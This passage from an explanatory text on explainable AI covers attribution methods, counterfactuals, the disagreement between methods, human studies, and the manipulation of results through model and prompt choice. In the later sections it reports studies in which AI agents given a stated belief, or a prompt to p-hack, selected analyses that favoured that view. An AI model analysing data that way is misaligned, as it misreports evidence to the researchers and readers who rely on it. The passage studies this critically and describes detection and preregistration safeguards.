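In the four-row loan table, an applicant with both income and savings scores 0.9 and an applicant with neither scores 0.2. Income's share of this 0.7 difference depends on the order in which we add the two inputs. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If savings come first, income then raises the score from 0.4 to 0.9, a gain of 0.5. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives each input its average gain over all possible orders. Income gets the average of 0.3 and 0.5, which is 0.4. Savings get the average of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3, so the two shares add up to the full 0.7.

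For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the gain from adding i to S. An input that never changes v gets zero, and two inputs that always make the same difference get equal shares.

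*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this rule into a widely used method called SHAP. Calculating the values exactly requires trying every set of inputs, and thirty inputs have over a billion sets. A version called KernelSHAP therefore tries a sample of sets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The fit counts very small and very large sets most heavily, and it requires the attributions to add up to the full difference. In the loan example, income alone adds 0.3 and savings alone add 0.2, which leaves 0.2 of the 0.7 unexplained. The fit splits this remainder equally, again giving 0.4 for income and 0.3 for savings.

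### What it means to leave an input out

A model needs a value for every input, so somebody has to decide how to replace the missing ones. The calculation above used "no". We could instead average over applicants. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the starting point becomes the average score, 0.5, and the applicant with both gets 0.225 for income and 0.175 for savings. The model is the same, but the explanation now compares her with an average applicant rather than with one who has neither.

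The choice matters more when inputs vary together. The earlier model starts at 0.2, adds 0.6 for a salary and ignores payroll accounts. If half of all applicants have both a salary and an account and the other half have neither, the average score is 0.5, and an applicant with both scores 0.8, which is 0.3 above average. If we fill in absent inputs from randomly chosen applicants, her salary gets the whole 0.3 and her account gets nothing. If we draw only on applicants who match the inputs already known, knowing about the account alone raises the expected score to 0.8, because anyone with an account also has a salary. The two inputs then get 0.15 each.

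The second option gives credit to an input that the model does not use, which would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether a model uses race. The first runs the model on people with a salary but no account, who do not appear in the records, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of handling absent inputs. The results of all eight are called Shapley values, so a report of SHAP values is incomplete unless it states which way was used.

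### Imitating the model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction with a local surrogate, a simple model that only has to imitate the black box near one case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case and runs the black box on each. It then fits a weighted sum with few terms to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and presents the weights of those terms as the explanation.

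Someone has to choose how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original. For the applicant with both income and savings, there are only three altered copies, which, with the original, make four cases. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives 0.40 to income and 0.30 to savings. If each changed answer halves a copy's weight, the figures are 0.43 and 0.33, and if it divides the weight by ten, they are 0.48 and 0.38. No rule determines which weighting is right. With many inputs, the copies are also a random sample, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction.

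Even a rough surrogate model can reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a test of a classifier that labeled online messages as Christian or atheist with 92.4% accuracy. LIME removed words from a message, put them back and recorded how the probabilities changed. The changes showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of that collection of messages and would fail on other documents.

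### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

Developers who have a network's parameters can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input rises slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed and the inputs vary. In the toy loan network, the applicant with both income and savings has a gradient of 0.5 for income and 0.4 for savings.

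A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a case. If a score rises with income up to $50,000 and then stays flat, the gradient for someone who earns $80,000 is zero, even though income may be the main reason for the high score. Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by starting from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line to the actual input x:

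IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For the loan network, the line runs from no income and no savings to both. On the first half, the neuron for "has both" is inactive and the gradient for income is 0.3. On the second half, the neuron is active and the gradient is 0.5. The average gradient is therefore 0.4 for income, and it is 0.3 for savings, the same as the Shapley values. Software replaces the integral with a sum, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

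The baseline again affects the attributions. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero, even if the pixel is part of a black cat.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even when they share a baseline. Suppose the output is x²y, both inputs are 1 and both baselines are 0. Shapley values give each input half of the output, while integrated gradients give two thirds to x and one third to y. Each method is based on a list of reasonable-sounding axioms. The original uniqueness claim for integrated gradients has counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms. Such proofs do not establish which axioms suit a particular question.

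### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

An applicant who has income but no savings scores 0.5, and a bank with a threshold of 0.6 refuses her. With savings she would score 0.9. "You would have got the loan if you had savings" is a valid counterfactual explanation, and anyone who can run the model can confirm it by changing that one input. The explanation does not depend on a baseline or a neighbourhood, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works internally.

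A valid counterfactual may still be useless as advice. It may name something the applicant cannot change, such as her age. Changing one input in a computer leaves the others fixed, but making the same change in real life may affect other things too. If she borrows money to show savings, she also takes on a debt, which might hurt her application under a model with more inputs. If she saves for three years, the bank may have replaced the model by then. A change that gets her approved also need not make her more likely to repay. For example, the earlier model based only on payroll accounts would approve her if she simply opened one.

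A model with thirty inputs can have many counterfactuals for a single refusal, and a change that is easy for one applicant may be impossible for another. Software can limit its search to changes that people could make, but someone has to specify which changes those are. For images, the smallest change that reverses an answer is often a pattern of altered pixels too faint to notice, which does little to explain why the model gave its first answer.

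### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when two methods named different inputs as the most important, ranked them differently, or gave the same input opposite signs. They did not mind if only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

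The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was worse on a network that sorted news by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on the importance of whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the scores that integrated gradients and another gradient method gave to single pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

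Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things and can both be right. Suppose a model adds twice the first input to the second, and the inputs are 1 and 5. The gradient ranks the first input higher, because a small increase in it has twice the effect of the same increase in the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero rank the second higher, because it contributes 5 of the output of 7. The COMPAS results fit this account. The plain gradient agreed with a smoothed version of itself, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

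Practitioners do not seem to choose between methods on these grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations, and those who saw a conflict chose KernelSHAP two thirds of the time when it was an option. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 said they either used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, but preferring explanations that match intuition is worrying because these methods are meant to reveal when a model does something unexpected.

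A better test of an explanation is how much of the model it captures. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations into predictors and compared these with the original models. The SHAP predictor matched best and the LIME predictor worst, although LIME's result depended heavily on how the predictor was built. An additive model fitted directly to the data did about as well as the SHAP predictor, which supports Rudin's advice to try a readable model first.

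Retraining a model can change the explanation of its predictions even if the explanation method stays the same. When two inputs always occur together, such as salary and payroll account, each retrained model may rely on a different one. Any ranking of the inputs by importance must then be wrong about one of the models, change between runs, or leave the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated.

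### Why attributions fail on what-if questions

Even with a single model and a single method, an attribution of zero does not mean that changing the input would make no difference. When the refused applicant with income but no savings is compared with an applicant who has neither, her savings get a Shapley value of zero, because both have no savings. Yet she would get the loan if she had savings.

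Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this failure is general for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of curves, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

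A case with one input illustrates the proof. Model A's score rises steadily with income, from 0 at no income to 0.5 at $50,000. Model B's score rises faster, reaches 0.6 at $40,000, and then falls to 0.5 at $50,000. With a baseline of no income, completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 under both models for an applicant who earns $50,000. A slightly higher income would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B, but she can't determine from the attribution which model scored her.

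The theorem assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. Under these assumptions, if a rule uses only the attribution to choose between any two ways the model might behave near the case, its worst-case chances of being right about each behaviour add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

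This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, with ten trained networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images.

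Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. By their formula, five random trials have at least a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. The number of trials needed grows quickly when several inputs have to change together. For ten pixels, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 trials. But an applicant who wants to know whether savings would help needs only one trial.

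Attributions remain valid under the theorem as a way to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs. People go wrong when they read them as advice, or as proof that a model ignores something.

### Do explanations help people judge a model?

Few researchers test their explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found 128 that included a study with people. A keyword search will miss some of these studies, but not enough to change the conclusion that they are rare.

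The most realistic recent trial is by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. They had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews using a model's risk score. Each person saw some cases with no explanation and others with one of the eight kinds of Shapley value, in random order and with the same display. No kind of explanation reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but three kinds raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a moderate gain in accuracy, and greater confidence does not prove that people followed the model when it was wrong. Still, a company that judged these three kinds of explanation by its analysts' confidence would have concluded that they were working.

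The same trial tested the measures researchers use in place of people, such as how quickly the model becomes uncertain when the top-ranked inputs are removed. None of them predicted which explanations people would find clear. Explanations that concentrated on a few inputs, which designers usually consider easier to read, were associated with lower confidence.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked how accurate an explanation has to be. They showed 200 people wavy curves that an imaginary AI sorted into two classes by a single peak or valley, hidden among others of similar size. A heat map was meant to mark the part of the curve that decided the class. For four groups, the marked part overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, each person predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves.

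| Overlap of the heat map with the true region | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the less accurate maps barely helped. The difference between the top two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Even with perfect maps, many people stayed near 50%, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern the AI used. Because the AI was imaginary, the researchers knew the correct explanation, which nobody does for a real network. Participants also had no relevant knowledge of their own to draw on, unlike a doctor reading a scan.

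Trials with doctors have mixed results. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. Advice from an AI changed their prescriptions considerably, but also showing them the importance of each input had no further influence. Whether the explanations affected doctors was unrelated to how useful they said they found them. The radiologists in the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite did benefit from a heat map.

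*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses when AI gave explanations with its answers. Most of these studies compared doctors before and after they received the AI's help, so the gain may come from the answer rather than the explanation. To separate the two, a trial needs a group that sees only the answer. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis that compared answers alone with explained answers and found no significant difference.

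Explanations can help with the narrower task of spotting a model's errors, which is closer to what a reviewer needs than a general feeling of understanding. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared two ways of explaining a prediction by showing similar examples. People who saw examples chosen with the help of important features rated wrong predictions as less correct on average than people who saw ordinary nearest neighbours did (2.49 against 2.83). Both groups rated correct predictions at about 4.3.

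### Questions that need access to the interior

Anyone who can run a model can compute SHAP values, fit a LIME surrogate or search for counterfactuals. Even without access to the model's internals, they can estimate gradients by slightly changing one input at a time. With enough queries, these methods can show which inputs affect a decision, in which direction, and what change would reverse it, but not what the network computes between input and output.

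The toy loan network has a neuron for "has both". A second network could instead have a neuron for "has neither", and add 0.5 for income, 0.4 for savings and 0.2 for that neuron. Its output would match the first network's for all four combinations of inputs and for every value in between. The two networks therefore have identical SHAP values, surrogates, gradients and counterfactuals, although they represent different things about an applicant. For the same reason, a regulator has to examine the activations to learn whether a bank's network has inferred an applicant's place of birth from her address.

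## Choosing models and prompts that give a wanted result

Since equally accurate models can work differently, a developer can choose between them for reasons other than accuracy. Other steps of a pipeline allow similar choices. An analyst may have three acceptable ways to fill gaps in the data, four suitable models and two sensible rules for leaving out odd records, which makes 24 configurations that an expert could defend. If the analyst runs all 24 and publishes only the one with the most welcome result, the publication will mislead its readers, even though they can find no error in it.

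### How often noise looks like a finding

Many fields judge a result by its p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so a single sound analysis of pure noise gives a false positive 5% of the time. Twenty independent analyses have about a 64% chance of giving at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). For an analyst who needs an effect in one particular direction, the chance of finding one is 2.5% with each analysis and about 40% with twenty.

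Real configurations are not independent, because they use the same records. If twenty configurations always gave the same answer, running them all would leave the chance at 5%. The chance for a real set usually lies between 5% and 64%, so 64% is only a guide.

P-hacking is trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting only that one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, cite Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which became famous for findings such as the claim that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared, and eighteen of its papers were retracted.

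The choice of analysis can change the result even when nobody cheats. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and co-authors gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

### Searching for a convenient explanation

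The same kind of search can produce a convenient explanation of a model. Suppose a company wants to claim that a certain variable hardly matters. It may find, among many accurate models, one whose SHAP values make the variable look unimportant, and then publish those values without saying anything false about that model.

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, tested how easily this works on 23 public data sets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict from a table. For each one, they trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) with the software's default settings and noted the variable with the largest average absolute SHAP value. They then ran an automated search of other models for an hour and checked whether those more accurate than the forest still ranked this variable in their top three. On about a third of the data sets, none of the more accurate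 models had dropped it from the top three, while on a similar share almost all of them had.

The forest is a weak standard, so if nearly every better model ranks other variables first, the forest's own ranking may be the unusual one. The result is still worrying, because the search optimized only for accuracy and produced the alternative explanations incidentally.

When Sharma and colleagues searched for models with low SHAP values as well as high accuracy, they found a suitable one for 15 of the 23 top variables within an hour, and for 14 of those within six minutes. A 12-hour search covering the top four variables in each data set failed for 20 of the 92. The direction of an apparent effect could also change. On a set of heart-disease records, greater height seemed to lower the risk in some models that were more accurate than the forest, while the forest and other models showed the opposite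 or no clear trend.

Redundant variables make such changes possible. In the earlier loan example, salaries and payroll accounts always occurred together, so a model could use either. A bank that wanted to claim it ignores salaries could publish the model that uses accounts. Sharma and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew which variables overlapped. They could reverse the sign of a variable's SHAP values without losing accuracy only when other variables carried the same information.

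They conclude that manipulation is impossible if all the inputs are independent. This is too strong if accuracy is measured only by a model's decisions. Suppose a loan should go to anyone who meets at least two of three independent conditions. A model that gives the conditions 4, 3 and 2 points and requires a total of 5 makes the right decision every time, and so does one that gives them 2, 3 and 4 points. SHAP values divide the points among the conditions, so they rank the first condition highest in the first model and lowest in the second.

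Sharma and colleagues suggest that an auditor with the data could look for such a search by training many plausible models and plotting a histogram of their explanations. A published explanation far out in the tail would be suspicious. However, an honest analyst will sometimes get such an explanation too, and the auditor's models may not resemble those that people in the field would try. They also suggest comparing the published pipeline with the analyst's code and with normal practice. Neither check will reveal a search that ended in an ordinary explanation. Sharma and colleagues offer evidence that published explanations can be manipulated in this way, but not that anyone has done so.

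### Choosing which counterfactual to disclose

Even with one model and one decision, a company can choose which counterfactual explanation to give. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender whose model uses income, gender and years worked. The lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with up to €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but the lender does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

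Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best one by the criterion the provider chose beforehand. This lender said it preferred explanations with few changes, so it should have disclosed the one that changes only gender. But an auditor cannot apply this definition without knowing the provider's real criterion, and a provider can choose a criterion after seeing the candidate explanations.

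In another of their examples, the model rejects a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. It would approve an otherwise identical man who earned €28,000, or a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job who earned €26,000. Either comparison could be used to explain the rejection. If the provider counts changes, the explanation that mentions gender is better because it needs two changes rather than three. If the provider rescales the inputs to run from 0 to 1 and measures distance, the explanation without gender is slightly better because its distance is 1.025 rather than 1.044. Both measures are standard, so the provider can defend either choice.

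Hinns and colleagues considered auditors who know all of the procedure for producing explanations, those who know part of it and those who see only the explanations. Cherry-picking proved very difficult to detect, even with full knowledge of the procedure. The usual measures of quality, such as the number of inputs altered, often varied more among honest explanations than cherry-picking changed them. The researchers therefore recommend fixing and standardising the procedure in advance instead of relying on detection.

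A suspicion about a particular input is easier to check. Changing only the recorded gender would expose the first lender's model, but it would miss a model in which changing gender affects the decision only if income is also raised.

### How a prompt can change a scientific conclusion

Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts, then run statistical tests on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion. They recreated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They collected 13 million labels, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task.

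They used these to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. In each test, they compared the result from human labels with the result from one configuration's labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if only one result was significant, or if both were significant but in opposite directions.

An honest researcher chooses a model and prompt without knowing which combinations give a wrong conclusion, so the risk of an accidental error is the average share of combinations that do. Manipulation is feasible if even one combination gives the wrong conclusion. For example, if nine of the 90 combinations of 18 models and five prompts are wrong, picking one at random carries a 10% risk of error, but someone who tries them all is certain to find a wrong result to report.

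| Wrong conclusion | Average risk of an accident with GPT-4o | Hypotheses for which some configuration gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A false positive | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| A real effect disappears | 31.7% | 98.1% |
| A real effect changes sign | 4.3% | 68.3% |

Baumann and colleagues combined the accidental errors into a single error rate, weighting hypotheses with and without a real effect equally. This rate ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest.

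The feasibility figures depend heavily on how many configurations the researchers tried. Ninety independent analyses of noise, each with the usual 5% error rate, would include at least one false positive 99% of the time. The 94.4% therefore doesn't prove that language models are worse than other flexible methods. With only the seven best models, false positives could be produced for 69.7% of hypotheses and real effects could be hidden for 68.1%. The rates of accidental error are more informative, since a false positive rate of 26% is about five times what the test is supposed to allow.

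Those rates can include cases where the human and model results hardly differ. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and model labels give 0.04, the study counts a false positive. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where the rate of false positives came close to 70%. But they also occurred far from it, and the estimates changed little when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

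*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95% accuracy can badly distort a result if its errors are related to what the researchers are studying. Suppose 30% of 1,000 Conservative sentences and 30% of 1,000 Labour sentences are right-wing. A model labels all of them correctly except for 100 left-wing Conservative sentences, which it labels right-wing. Its accuracy is 95%, but its labels put the right-wing share at 40% for the Conservatives and 30% for Labour. If the parties did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a million.

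*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found a milder version of the problem when it used several language models to relabel the data of an education trial. Every model's labels showed that the programme had a significant benefit, but the estimated size of the benefit varied a good deal. A model's agreement with the trusted labels did not reliably predict the size or direction of the error in its estimate.

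GPT-4o was the best model Baumann and colleagues tested, but later models have long outperformed it. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, the latest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. They asked two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which should be none because the reviews predate widely available language models. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be about half the time.

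The researchers counted a result as manipulated if it was at least three percentage points too high. On the peer reviews, the most misleading configuration labelled 13% as AI-written, but none of the five newest models reached 3% with any configuration. On the food diaries, several recent models still passed the 53% mark. That mark is low for 100 pairs of days, since tossing a coin for each pair would reach it 31% of the time. Only two results, both from one model, reached 59%, the level at which a test on 100 pairs would find a significant effect. These results suggest that newer models are harder to steer on simple questions. The study did not repeat the 37 tasks, so it does not update the 31% and 50% found on them.

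### AI agents as data analysts

Language models can also act as agents that carry out a whole analysis, from cleaning the data to drafting the report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tests whether stating a belief in the prompt is enough to steer the result. It covers four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph expressing one view and 20 received one expressing the opposite. All 40 had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and no prompt asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then selected one of the 100 to report.

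On immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey. The effects estimated by teams with pro-immigration and anti-immigration views differed by 0.028 on average. For the agents the difference was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection with welfare attitudes. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.008. Both groups had the same shuffled data, so this gap can only come from how they analysed it.

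In the first round, the two groups got almost the same results. The gap grew over the following rounds, as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report. For example, two agents with opposite beliefs found nearly identical negative effects of immigration. The anti-immigration agent treated the effect as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and then adjusted for them.

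Most of the final analyses passed review. A different AI model passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the gaps described above include only these. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of them (78%). The reviewers often disagreed, so these rates are not precise. Like readers of a published paper, they also saw only a summary of each final analysis, not the 99 analyses that the agent had discarded.

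In a larger experiment, Bertran and colleagues had agents based on four language models perform 4,946 analyses of three data sets: the red-card records, a trial of AI assistance for programmers and American election surveys. The prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two extremes by 34 percentage points on the election data and by 66 on the programming trial.

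An AI auditor read the complete record of each run and accepted 3,303 of them. It rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking prompt and 21% of those with the sceptical prompt. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it.

The two studies differ on whether belief alone matters. Bertran and colleagues found only modest differences between agents told the hypothesis was plausible and agents told it was implausible. The most likely reason is that the agents in the two studies did different amounts of searching. Miao and colleagues required each agent to fit 100 models, and beliefs made almost no difference in the first ten. Bertran and colleagues set no such quota. They also recorded whether an agent judged the hypothesis supported, and that judgment can stay the same while the estimated effect changes.

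Bertran and colleagues also fixed in advance which quantity the agents had to estimate, but this probably explains less than the number of rounds does, because Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they did the same. An experiment that varied only the number of rounds would test this explanation. If it is right, people who mention their expectations to an AI analyst are most at risk when they also let it try many analyses. One such run cost Miao and colleagues only about $1.68.

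### Committing before the results exist

Preregistration is the traditional safeguard against p-hacking. Before collecting any data, researchers deposit a dated plan that states their hypothesis, the data they will exclude and the test they will use. They then follow the plan and report the result, whatever it is. This works because researchers cannot tune their analysis to data they have not yet collected. But once a language model is public, they can try different configurations first and then preregister the one that gives the result they want.

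Thomas and colleagues therefore propose preregistering an analysis for a model that nobody can use yet. Researchers choose their prompts and settings using current models, then register them with a rule for which future models qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, they run the registered analysis on it and report the result. For the models in the study, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

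In the peer-review task, 17 of the 23 configurations that gave a false result on one model did not give it on the next, and in the food task 32 of 44 did not. In Thomas and colleagues' own preregistered experiment, six of the seven misleading configurations also failed to repeat the false result on the next release. These rates make the method look somewhat better than it is. A configuration that answered by coin toss would pass the 53% mark 31% of the time, so 69% of its successes would fail to repeat, which is close to the 73% in the food task. The results show that lucky findings tend to disappear on a new model. They are weaker evidence about a prompt that pushes every model in the same direction, because it could pass the test each time.

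Genuine effects persisted about as often when the model was changed as when the same model was used to measure again. But preregistration in any form does not show that the registered analysis was the right choice. Someone who knows from experience which methods favour a certain conclusion can register one of those.

### Checking labels against people

Researchers who use model labels can have people label a random sample of the texts. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time. Adding the model's labels for the remaining texts without correction raised the rate to between 30% and 40%.

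A small sample will miss many real effects. If the true shares of right-wing sentences in two parties' manifestos are 40% and 30%, a test on 50 sentences from each party will detect the difference only about 18% of the time. Even with 1,000 human labels, the combined risk of a wrong conclusion was still about 20%.

Statistical corrections use the human sample to estimate a model's errors and adjust the result for them. The two that Baumann and colleagues tested reduced false positives to about the level of human labels alone, but their rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than the uncorrected mixture's. Human labels also do not prevent p-hacking later, when researchers choose which groups to compare or which records to leave out.

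### Showing all the results

Baumann and colleagues ask researchers to report every model and prompt they tried, and Bertran and colleagues want them to publish the exact prompts along with the code and data. If only one of twenty configurations gave a positive result, readers who see all twenty will give that result little weight. But readers have to trust that the list is complete, because a researcher can leave out the failures. Software that records every run automatically would help, unless the researcher also runs models outside it.

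A specification curve displays the results of many analyses. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs the combinations, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks beneath each one which options produced it. Miao and colleagues built such a curve for the immigration question from 4,392 analyses that had passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one. Analyses tended to give negative effects when they measured how many immigrants live in a country and positive effects when they measured new arrivals.

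Readers can see from the curve that the answer depends on how immigration is measured, which a single published estimate would have hidden, but they cannot tell which measure is right. Counting how many analyses reach each answer does not settle this, because the count depends on how many variants of each option the researcher included. The researcher can therefore also steer the result by choosing the options.

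### How unusual is a published result?

To judge one published result against the whole range, Miao and colleagues introduce the m-value, short for multiverse value:

m = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀) }

Here t₀ is the published result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those without major errors. If 12 of 1,000 such analyses give a result at least as low as the published one, m is 2 × 0.012, or 0.024. An m-value varies the analysis while keeping the data fixed, whereas a p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers imagined new data.

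Nobody can list every reasonable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. AI agents, some with opposing beliefs and some with no stated belief, analyse the data many times. Software logs everything they try, including what they would not have reported, and an AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors. The m-value depends on where the published result falls among the results of the remaining analyses. Producing the full set of analyses for the immigration question cost about $100.

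The middle 95% of that collection ranged from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones. Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by human teams within it. If the teams had picked analyses at random from the collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

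Miao and colleagues read this excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting. The excess could also arise because people and agents analyse data differently, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, not that it is wrong. If most agents overlook a necessary correction, the one analyst who makes it will get a low m-value. A false result can also get a high m-value, because all the analyses use the same data, which may be flawed.

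The m-value also depends on which agents and prompts produced the collection. When the researchers repeated the procedure with another company's agent, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. This suggests that the choice of agent has little effect, though both agents may overlook the same methods.

### Finding choices that nobody listed

Specification curves and audits usually start from a fixed list of choices, such as which variables to include, and that list may omit an important choice. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) notes that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from the analyses of Bertran and colleagues did not fit the list used to classify them, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion.

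ForkSCOPE builds the list of decisions by using a language model to read the code and report of each analysis. The model extracts every decision and links it to the lines that carry it out. The software merges decisions that differ only in wording, then groups alternatives that answer the same question, such as different ways to treat missing values. A person settles the doubtful cases and can check any entry against the original code. The links also expose decisions that appear in the code but not in the written report, which Balaji and colleagues call silent decisions.

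A reviewer can use the resulting map to find every analysis that involved a questionable choice, even if the choice isn't mentioned in the report. Balaji and colleagues leave it to people to judge which choices are sound. The map also cannot include an option that none of the collected analyses used, or a run that somebody deleted before handing over the files.

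## Reading a network's internal representations

A regulator who wants to know whether a bank's network has inferred applicants' place of birth needs access to its activations, which requires either a copy of the model or the developer's help. Probes and sparse autoencoders show what information the activations contain. Activation patching and steering test whether the output depends on the activations by changing them. Circuit tracing gives the fullest explanation, a proposed series of steps from an input to an output, but this explanation also needs the most checking.

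### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a chosen property from a network's activations. A linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)
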